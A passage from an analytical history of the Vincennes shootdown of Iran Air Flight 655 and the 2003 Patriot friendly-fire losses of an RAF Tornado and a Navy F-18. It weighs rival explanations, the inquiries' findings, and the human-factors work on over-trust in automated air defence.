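The tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty could not explain this from the tapes, so he asked the Navy for medical help, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist flew to Bahrain. They arrived after the formal hearing closed on 19 July, so they had at most nine days before Fogarty signed his report.

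Their explanation was scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress disregard or misperceive whatever conflicts with a belief they have already formed. On this view, the coordinator decided at 0650Z that he was watching an F-14, and everything that followed seemed to confirm it, as the aircraft ignored warnings and kept coming. He expected an attacking fighter to dive, so at the critical moment he saw a dive. Fogarty added that the coordinator thought the officer in charge of his team was inexperienced and weak, so he began to act as the leader himself, and the others accepted what he told them.

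The evidence that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted what he read was indirect. He was plainly agitated and had no apparent reason to lie. The medical team wrote only that the concept "could seem as applying in this case", and Fogarty only that distortion "may have played a major role". They had no way to test the idea on him, and inferred it largely because the tapes had ruled out a correct reading.

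The timing is a problem for the medical explanation. The coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14 from 0650Z, but he reported its altitude correctly for more than three minutes after that, as it climbed from about 6,000 to about 11,000 feet. If this belief distorted his perception, it did so only in the last half-minute. A defender of the explanation could plausibly reply that tension peaked then, with the aircraft nearly at the ship, but this reply makes the explanation hard to refute.

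Fogarty also allowed that the error might have been an ordinary slip. During the last minute, the aircraft's range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were nearly the same numbers. At 0654Z it was 12 miles away at a little over 12,000 feet. Someone listening for altitude could have mistaken a correct report of closing range, such as "twelve, eleven, ten," for a dive. The coordinator might also have read the wrong line on the small display. Either mistake would explain why the error began so late, because the two numbers had been far apart until then. But if only his listeners were mistaken, that doesn't explain the coordinator's testimony that he reported a falling altitude.

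Shared errors also cast doubt on how many independent witnesses Fogarty had. The identification supervisor and another operator both remembered the Mode III code as 6675, when the aircraft had sent 6760 throughout. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall. Two men misremembering independently would be unlikely to produce the same four digits, so at least one probably got the number from the other or from a common report. The three men who supported the coordinator's account of the descent may have formed their accounts in a similar way.

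### Track 4474 and track 4131

In interviews with Dotterway between 1990 and 1992, Captain Rogers gave another explanation for the reported descent. He said the operator had read his display correctly but was looking at the wrong aircraft.

Ships and aircraft in a naval force share their radar pictures over a data link called Link 11, and each unit labels its tracks with numbers from its own block. Aegis replaced the Vincennes's number for Flight 655, 4474, with the Sides's number, 4131, and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. Meanwhile, according to Rogers, the destroyer USS Spruance in the Gulf of Oman gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane that was coming down to check in with a radar aircraft. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then joined the link and brought the A-6's track into the Vincennes's picture under the number Aegis had just dropped for the airliner.

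Rogers said that when the supposed F-14 was about 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the four digits on a keypad when he should have selected the symbol on his screen. He got data for the A-6 and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Fogarty's own timeline strongly supports part of this. At 0652Z an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474, which belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, for five seconds. The table compares that reading with Flight 655 at the 20-mile point and with the version the crew reported that evening.

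| | Flight 655 at 20 miles (track 4131) | Distant aircraft (track 4474) | Crew's report of the engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 nautical miles | 110 nautical miles | 9 nautical miles |
| Bearing from the ship | 021 degrees | 139 degrees | 005 degrees |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet | 11,900 feet | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 360 knots | 448 knots | 445 knots |

The speeds are the best evidence for Rogers. Flight 655 never flew faster than about 385 knots before the missiles hit it, and Fogarty did not explain the crew's figure of 445 knots. The distant aircraft's speed of 448 knots would explain that figure very well.

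Dotterway tried to test the whole account statistically. She plotted eighteen altitudes that crew members remembered against the times they gave for them. The altitudes showed a moderate downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. She then removed two that seemed out of place and the seven closest to the airliner's true altitude. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.84, and she concluded that the men were describing a second aircraft, probably the A-6.

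This is weak evidence, because once every memory that matches the climbing airliner is discarded, the rest will not match it. Six of the nine that remain lie between 7,000 and 7,800 feet, and Fogarty attributed figures in that range to Flight 655 passing through 7,800 feet as it fell. Another came from a man who had heard that the aircraft had "dropped in altitude 5-6000 ft". Dotterway plotted this as an altitude of 5,500 feet, but it may describe the size of the drop.

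Fogarty had considered a data link problem but rejected it, because he found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. He concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur". Cox, writing for the Navy's history office thirty years later, nonetheless treats Rogers's version as established. He writes that the answer Rogers received was true "but for the wrong aircraft", a Navy jet descending towards its carrier.

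These two statements contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing 4131. Rogers's story depends on one aircraft having held 4474 after another gave it up, which the timeline confirms. The released version of Fogarty's report includes neither the captain's question nor the operator's answer.

Rogers's story is harder to reconcile with the reports that came just before he fired. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, so the track was gone by about 0653:45Z at the latest. By Fogarty's reckoning, the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct then, and the false descent came afterwards. The coordinator also reported the falling altitudes with ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, but the distant aircraft's data would have shown a range of 110. He remembered the track number changing to 4131 when the approaching aircraft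 was still more than 30 miles away, though he could have learned of the change later.

However, two crew members recalled a descent starting between 25 and 20 miles, when track 4474 was on the system. If they were right, a misleading answer about the A-6 could have started the idea of a dive, which others then repeated. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle, which seems fair. The mix-up probably happened, and it may have supplied both the speed the crew used and the idea of a descent, but it can't by itself account for what the coordinator said in the last half-minute.

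More analysis of the published data is unlikely to settle the question about track number 4474. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuits, and the tapes omit the senior officers' consoles, so the answer depends on the crew's memory. The released report contains no recollection from the operator who selected 4474, and it gives only one altitude for the distant aircraft, which cannot show whether it was descending.

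The answer affects how to classify the case. A coordinator who saw a climb and called it a dive contradicted a correct system, while an operator who typed an old track number and read out the result was following the system, which had displayed accurate data for the wrong aircraft.

### The criticism of Captain Rogers

The official reviewers began with the situation in which Rogers found himself. His critics asked how he had got into it.

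Commander David Carlson of the Sides was the first to go public. In September 1989 he wrote in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, that other officers in the Gulf had called the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" and that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit". The Los Angeles Times called his article unusually frank in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Four years later *Proceedings* published *Vincennes case study*, a long reconstruction based on interviews with Carlson and Rogers and on video that Navy journalists shot on the cruiser's bridge.

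The dispute over the captain goes back to 2 June, a month before the shootdown, when an Iranian frigate stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. The Vincennes came close, and Rogers ordered the Sides to take position 1,500 yards astern of the frigate. Captain Robert Hattan, Carlson's predecessor in command of the Sides, objected over the radio that this would inflame the situation. The task force staff agreed with him, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. In his book *Storm Center*, Rogers dated the episode to 14 June and presented himself as the cautious party. He later accepted that the date was wrong.

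According to Cox, on the morning of 3 July Rogers took his ship 50 miles off its assigned station towards the Strait of Hormuz, and the squadron commander ordered it back. The ship turned north again at full speed after the helicopter reported gunfire. The helicopter had flown closer to the boats than its four-mile limit allowed, as its pilot conceded under oath, although he later denied it in a published letter.

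Rogers gave two reasons for heading north. He wanted the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles, and he lost radio contact with it beyond 15 miles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, however, the helicopter could fly away from danger three times as fast as the ship could come to meet it, and the airspace around it was already within range of the cruiser's missiles. This seems to answer the safety concern, but it doesn't address the loss of radio contact.

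The order of events is the most damaging point. In Fogarty's account, two boats turned towards the American ships before 0639Z, when Rogers asked for permission to fire. He received it at 0641Z. In July 1992, Crowe told a House committee that the boats had turned towards the Vincennes "at time 42". If so, Rogers had reported closing boats three minutes before they turned, and he had crossed into Iranian waters by the time they did. The video shows one boat crew relaxing on deck as the cruiser passed, and Iranian shells falling hundreds of yards short some 45 seconds after the Americans opened fire.

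Fogarty had evidence for the other side. The Vincennes's helicopter had already come under fire, lookouts on both ships reported small-arms fire from the boats, and men below decks on the Vincennes heard what might have been rounds hitting the bow. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly in the surface fight as well as in the air. Rogers did not strictly need the permission he requested, but said his training was always to ask. Fogarty's criteria for the boats are defensible if the boats were closing. Crowe's remark casts doubt on that, although he was recalling a detail four years later and told the congressmen that he would not confuse them with the times.

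Carlson also criticised himself. He told the magazine that he had already judged the aircraft no threat when he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot. He wondered aloud what Rogers was doing, then decided that a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team "must know something I don't know". He learned only after the missiles hit that his own men had identified an airliner. This supports Fogarty's narrower version of what Carlson had concluded, rather than Cox's claim that he had already recognised a civilian aircraft. Carlson said he might have called Rogers if his men had come forward, and he believed that the available information, properly handled, would have prevented the shootdown. The reputation of Aegis made a correction less likely, because Carlson deferred to it even though he had judged the aircraft better with a simpler radar.

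The criticisms of Rogers and of his crew are compatible. If the Vincennes had stayed on station, her crew would not have met Flight 655 in the middle of a gun battle, and Rogers would have had more time and attention for the air picture. His conduct of the surface action was therefore a cause of the disaster. But it does not explain why a crewman looking at a rising altitude reported a falling one, and a captain who had done nothing provocative could still have received that report.

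Outside the United States, the airliner's failure to answer the radio calls got more attention. Crowe had called that failure significantly negligent and held Iran principally responsible for letting the flight leave during a battle. The International Civil Aviation Organization's finding that the calls were unclear undercut his judgment. According to the Naval Institute article, the Navy had conceded much the same in its submission to the investigators, saying that only the call from the Sides, about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that no pilot could have thought it was meant for someone else. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

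### What the Navy changed

Fogarty made three recommendations about Aegis itself, each corresponding to a failure on 3 July. He asked the Navy to find out why the crowded internal voice circuits had degraded, to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and to find a way to make the range gate on the direct-query box follow the track an operator had selected. If the large screens had shown altitude, Rogers could have seen the airliner climbing without asking anyone. The identification supervisor would probably not have picked up a military code from Bandar Abbas if the gate had followed the airliner.

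Crowe wanted further changes to the displays after he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction of the engagement at a mock-up of the Aegis room on Wallops Island, Virginia. He came away thinking that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from everything else. He asked for the large screen to mark a track as "ascending" or "descending", which would have saved operators from comparing successive readings, and for more work on adapting the displays to rapid decisions. These requests are odd given his view that the report of a descent had made no difference, though he could reasonably want to fix a flaw that had not been decisive this time.

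Fogarty also wanted Rogers to strengthen the air defence coordinator's post and to relieve the officer beside the coordinator of radio duties. He wanted crews to train with target drones that imitated airliners, sent civil codes and flew close to simulated enemies. He drafted a new warning that would quote an aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a landmark, but Crist rejected it because the task force had already revised the wording. Another proposal was to notify Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had been assigned 14,000 feet for its short flight to Dubai. Crist rejected this proposal too and left the matter to the civil aviation authorities.

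Fogarty thought stress might have played a significant part, so he asked for a study of how it affects people who work with systems like Aegis, and for the Navy to consider using a psychological profile to select them. Crist suggested measuring human performance in battle simulations to see how crews coped when information and stress peaked together. Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Navy later set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied teams in simulated air defence engagements to develop better training and displays.

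Dotterway thought that stress had mattered less than Fogarty supposed, and that the larger fault was that nothing in the system of people and machines alerted the crew when they confused one aircraft with another. Her statistics do not prove that this is what happened, but the gap she pointed to was real. None of Fogarty's three recommendations about Aegis would have told an operator that a track's number had changed.

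## The Patriot shootdowns of March and April 2003

Recordings from the Vincennes showed investigators that the ship's computers had been right. In 2003 the Patriot computers were wrong, and investigators had less evidence to explain why. The US Army classified its inquiries. Britain published a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, and US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, published brief findings on the Tornado and the F-18. The rest of the public evidence comes from a panel of Pentagon advisers, John Hawley's work for the Army, and reporters, one of whom had lived with the battalion that later shot down the F-18.

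### False missiles before the invasion

The Patriot batteries in Kuwait and Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that they had no general air defence role in the war, only a right to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The crews therefore had little reason to fire at anything their computers labelled an aircraft, and the main danger they posed to allied pilots was that a computer would label a plane a missile.

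The software had many opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Coalition pilots flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in ten thousand, the crews would have faced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board pointed out that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

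False missile detections were common. Robert Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, describes what he saw in Kuwait as a reporter attached to the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. Radar screens sometimes showed a friendly aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile, and more often showed a missile where there was nothing. Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching an apparent Iraqi missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

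Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen tracks like these before Kuwait. One officer described them in daily reports for higher command, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the soldiers could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the invasion, according to an internal Army briefing that the Army mistakenly posted on a public website. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs reported that nobody warned allied pilots either.

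Dismissing a track as false was also dangerous, because intelligence officers were predicting an Iraqi first strike with chemical or biological weapons. When a Patriot crew shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, one of the soldiers at first wondered whether it was real.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit the second at 17,938 feet, just after it began its descent. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

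The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their radar. Patriot's software recognises a hostile missile by its flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types that exist around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started to descend. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was likely to use.

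An IFF query to the track brought no reply. This must have looked like confirmation, but the software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track, so the crew learned nothing new from it.

The Tornado's IFF system had a fault that the two airmen did not know about. Ground staff had tested Mode IV, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and the board learned that some power failures did not show up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked his switches at the right times, and the board ruled out that he had turned the system off. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the airmen could use them only if they knew it had failed.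 The board also found the instructions on the subject misleading.

The Patriot battery's operators had not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. This finding is hard to reconcile with a power failure, since a transponder without power presumably could not have answered in Mode I either. The missing codes would have mattered only if the fault was confined to Mode IV.

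The battery had very poor links to other people who might have been able to tell the crew what they were looking at. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and without a data link they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected the poor links had made it harder for the battery to get its Mode I codes.

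The Defense Science Board found that isolation was a wider problem, writing that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". In a postwar briefing on lessons learned, the Army urged commanders to make "every effort" to keep batteries from operating autonomously, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

The self-defence rule made the isolation more dangerous, because the crew could fire at an anti-radiation missile without asking anyone. They had about a minute to decide. The RAF board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the two airmen, but the crew believed it would let a missile get closer to their radar.

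The crew approved a shot at what they took to be a missile heading for them. The board's summary leaves out whether Patriot was in semi-automatic or automatic mode, but it describes the crew as deciding and launching, which suggests that somebody authorised the shot rather than merely letting it happen. This is not certain, because the Defense Science Board called the way crews operated Patriot in the war "largely automatic".

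The inquiries gave the faulty transponder different weight. Central Command blamed it for the misidentification, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command also found that the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but thought the rules were not robust enough. It listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

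The British coroner, Andrew Walker, was harsher. He ruled in 2006 that the deaths were "entirely avoidable" and that the Patriot crew had been inadequately trained, as BBC News reported in *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He also criticised whoever had put an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path. The RAF board had found a related fault in the return procedures, which did not take into account where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, which weakens early press reports that the airmen had strayed from a safe corridor.

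### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery, 24 March

About a day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 some 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot responded by firing an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, Fox News reported from a Central Command briefing. According to the Defense Science Board, he had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared an attack by this type of missile.

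According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had taken cover and left the system running automatically, and it identified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is right, nobody approved the lock-on or was at the console to cancel it. Central Command said it was investigating, but the Defense Science Board's public summary mentions only the pilot's mistake, so the account of the unattended battery comes from press reporting.

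It is also unclear whether the battery would have fired. The Los Angeles Times described the lock-on as preparation for a launch, but Patriot radars often locked onto allied aircraft without the battery firing. An article on the F-16 incident in the newsletter Trench Art draws on Benjamin Lambeth's account of the air war, *The Unseen War*, which described pilots releasing chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard and calling the controllers aboard radar planes to make a Patriot break its lock. One F-16 pilot complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis".

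Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking him but not whose it was, and that he "did the right thing". Coyle may well be right, given that the pilot had a warning on his instruments, an unidentified radar on the ground and very little time. His situation was much like that of the Patriot crew that had fired at the Tornado.

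### The F-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted a safeguard that would keep the speed of automatic mode. According to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby so the system could track and classify objects without firing at them. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch. Hawley later wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that putting launchers on standby became standard practice in some units and was not a good way to prevent automatic engagements.

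The safeguard was weak because it applied to the launchers rather than to individual targets, so operators could let Patriot fire without approving a shot.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was finishing a bombing mission over Iraq and was due to return to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, Patriot crews were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the 5th Battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in this area. White knew about the Tornado shootdown and had written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", but his father told Riggs that news of the shootdown was the only warning the pilots had received.

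According to Riggs's sources in the Army, Echo Battery's screens showed friendly aircraft in the area but displayed White's F-18 as a ballistic missile. The symbol did not resemble the false tracks the crew had seen before. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, and the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery itself. The sources said the battalion's command post also saw the supposed missile, along with another object that the system had labelled unknown.

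Patriot's computers calculate a missile's launch and impact points from its track, so an error in the track would have carried over into both. The two points were therefore weaker corroboration than they must have seemed. The agreement between batteries was better evidence, unless the same problem affected them all.

Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, broadly supports this account. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, whose staff "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two interceptors launched. Operators at both batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

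According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired at once.

Hawley and Central Command differ on what the officer intended. In Hawley's account, he meant only to get ready, not to fire yet. Central Command wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which implies that they meant to fire. It also found that they had violated procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, but gave no details. Both accounts could be true if the staff expected to fire within seconds but thought another step remained. Hawley's account would explain the violation as a misunderstanding, whereas a staff that had already decided to fire would have got the launch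 they wanted.

In both versions, the tactical director approved a change in the launchers' status, Echo Battery's crew carried it out, and nobody knowingly approved a shot at an aircraft. In Hawley's version, nobody approved the launch itself.

An operator could check a track by pressing a tab for further data, which would show whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that the interceptors were already leaving the launchers before anyone could do so. Like the airliner's altitude on the Vincennes, the speed that might have exposed the mistake was not on the main display.

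The last chance was to abort the interceptors in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided there had been enough evidence to do this and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easy it was to foresee.

Navy officials gave White's father an account that supports Hawley. White radioed that he could see two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. If that figure is about right, the officer would have had less than ten seconds to realise that his order had caused a launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, check it and stop the missiles.

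Another crew in the same battalion caught the error that night. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screens showed the other F-18 in White's flight change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the crew had orders to launch, but they were farther from the front and had more time, so their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The aircraft returned safely to the carrier.

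The next day Echo Battery's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and was authorized to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Both incidents are cases of correct rescue, in which people stopped a mistaken engagement, although the accounts of both depend on unnamed sources.

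### Postol's explanation of the false tracks

Central Command did not explain why the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was already a well-known critic of Patriot, having found that it performed far worse in the 1991 Gulf War than the Army had claimed. Soon after the shootdowns he suspected that the problem was how the system interpreted IFF signals, but in 2004 he suggested that the Patriot radars had been interfering with one another.

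A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its signal takes to return. If a battery picks up another battery's signal, its computer can calculate a false distance and register an object that isn't there. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports Postol's view that this might have happened to neighboring batteries, and that their computers might then have matched the false objects with real aircraft nearby, which would make a friendly plane appear to a crew as a missile.

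John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, said that the Army had never planned to use so many Patriot batteries so close to other radars. This would help explain why the soldiers in Kuwait had not seen such tracks before.

Postol's second claim was that a fault in the interceptors' homing was also to blame. Each interceptor carries its own guidance system and should search for its target only in a limited area. He argued that two of them had made large course corrections to reach the jets, which were on very different paths from the supposed targets. If so, a false track alone would not have killed anyone.

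The table sets these claims against what official and Army sources have made public.

| Claim | F-18 | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Radar interference produced a false track | Hawley reports that the false missile track was later put down to electromagnetic interference | The Ministry of Defence describes a real aircraft that met broad criteria |
| The interference came from other Patriot batteries | No public confirmation | No public confirmation |
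| The computers matched a false track to a real aircraft | Central Command found that the batteries took the aircraft for a missile, but gave no reason | The Ministry of Defence's account does not require it |
| The interceptor steered far from its expected path | No public confirmation | No public confirmation |

Postol was therefore probably right about interference in the case of the F-18, though Hawley does not identify its source. Postol's explanation fits the Tornado poorly, because the RAF board could account for that aircraft's classification by its descent and silent transponder alone. The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions neither interference nor homing. It does support his more general point that Patriot's software and displays were partly at fault, describing them as a poor match for the conditions of the war. Raytheon refused interviews to MIT Technology Review,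 but its spokesman emphasised the Defense Science Board's findings about problems beyond Patriot.

Hawley's descriptions of the F-18 case differ slightly. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote of a false missile track and added that Patriot "engaged and destroyed" the F-18. Under the earlier description, the computer was following a real aircraft and mislabelled it. The later one allows for the computer following a missile that did not exist, with the real aircraft close enough for the interceptors to find. Postol's suggestion that the computers matched false objects to real aircraft would fall between the two.

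Whether a more careful operator could have saved White depends partly on what the computer was tracking. If it was tracking his aircraft, an operator who checked the data would probably have seen an aircraft's speed. If it was tracking something that did not exist, the speed would also have been false, perhaps as fast as a missile's, and checking it might have reassured the crew that the target was a missile.

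Nobody can replay the track to find out because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board wrote that, for the incidents in general, there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The best remaining evidence comes from Alpha Battery, where the officers examined the flight data for a similar track and did not fire. This suggests the same check could have worked at Echo Battery if its crew had made it before the launchers came to ready.

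## Why the Patriot crews trusted wrong classifications, and what the Army changed

By 2003 the Army had spent more than a decade encouraging Patriot crews to trust the system's software, even though, according to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that its automatic logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct the problem in later versions, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons, wrote in its report for 2004 that testing of the newest Patriot version and the war in Iraq had both "revealed significant problems".

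### How automatic mode became normal

Some people in the Army had opposed its early instruction not to use Patriot's automatic mode. Between the late 1970s and 1984, while Hawley was working on studies for Patriot's development, some argued that automatic should be the preferred way to fight. His group's results contradicted this view, showing that against ordinary aircraft the logic was too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. The mode stayed in the system because Safeguard had already supplied it and because planners could imagine Cold War battles in which it would help.

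The Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 so that it could engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. By April of that year, scientists were publicly disputing the Army's claims of success. Hawley takes no position on how many Scuds the crews hit, but he says the claims left the Army "very full of itself" over Patriot. This pride led to complacency, which led to unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode. There were also anecdotal reports of crews nearly engaging friendly aircraft because of classification errors in that mode. None of these incidents ended in a shootdown, and they do not seem to have prompted any changes. After the war, the Army reduced both the experience level of its crews and the training it gave them.

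Hawley was then at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defence school, working on a project on automating command and control. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He could not persuade the people developing the system and its training, so in 1992 he wrote a paper to focus the discussion, but did not publish it. In 2004 he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (the Iraq war).

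That compliment is hard to check, because the version that Hawley and two colleagues published in 2005 already discusses the shootdowns. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), a report on work he did in 1992 and 1993, is a better guide to what he was warning about beforehand. In it he named Patriot as a weapon whose operators had turned from controllers into monitors, and described two dangers of "clumsy" automation. Operators lose track of the situation, so they notice abnormal events late and take too long to choose a response. They also lose skills they no longer practise. He did not oppose automation, and wrote that engagements had become too fast for any other approach.

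These warnings were sound, but they would have applied almost as well to an airline cockpit. Hawley himself later acknowledged that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make with a given system, but are poor at predicting when those errors will happen or how many there will be.

### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, emailed the Army Research Laboratory for help in making operators vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He thought the crews had shown a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted an explanation of how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than another minute-by-minute reconstruction.

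Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards of inquiry's documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Their causal model starts with the designers and what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions without thinking about how this affects the people who remain. Patriot's operators were expected to do whatever the system could not, but nobody had paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them. Developers knew that the software misclassified some tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had checked this assumption.

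The software's weaknesses then stopped getting attention. Developers looked for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence, while crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley quotes classified inquiry reports in which investigators criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". He describes a culture that prized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

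Training reinforced the habit. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine. According to Hawley and colleagues, an operator needs to know the facts about the system and the threat, work out what to do in the situation on the screen, and know which buttons carry out that decision. Patriot courses taught the facts and the buttons but largely skipped the judgement. Crews still passed their evaluations because the evaluations tested the drills. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

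The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's coordination centre, where the fatal decisions of 2003 were made. In the team's model, all of this produced automation bias before the crews fired their first missile of the war.

The model is persuasive as a history but weaker as a test of what caused the two losses. The general who commissioned it had already named excessive trust as the problem, and Hawley had been making a similar argument for twelve years. The team studied what had gone wrong without comparing those crews to crews that had avoided such errors. Alpha Battery could have provided that comparison. Its officers held their fire on the night Echo Battery shot down the F-18, and it belonged to the same battalion and presumably shared Echo's training and culture. The extra time Alpha had can explain the difference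 between them, but culture and training can't.

Excessive trust also explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F-18 shootdown. By 2 April commanders were wary enough to keep launchers on standby, and in Hawley's account the tactical director was mistaken about which mode the batteries were in. That mistake reflects ignorance of how the system worked more than trust in its output, so it supports the part of the model that concerns training.

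### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

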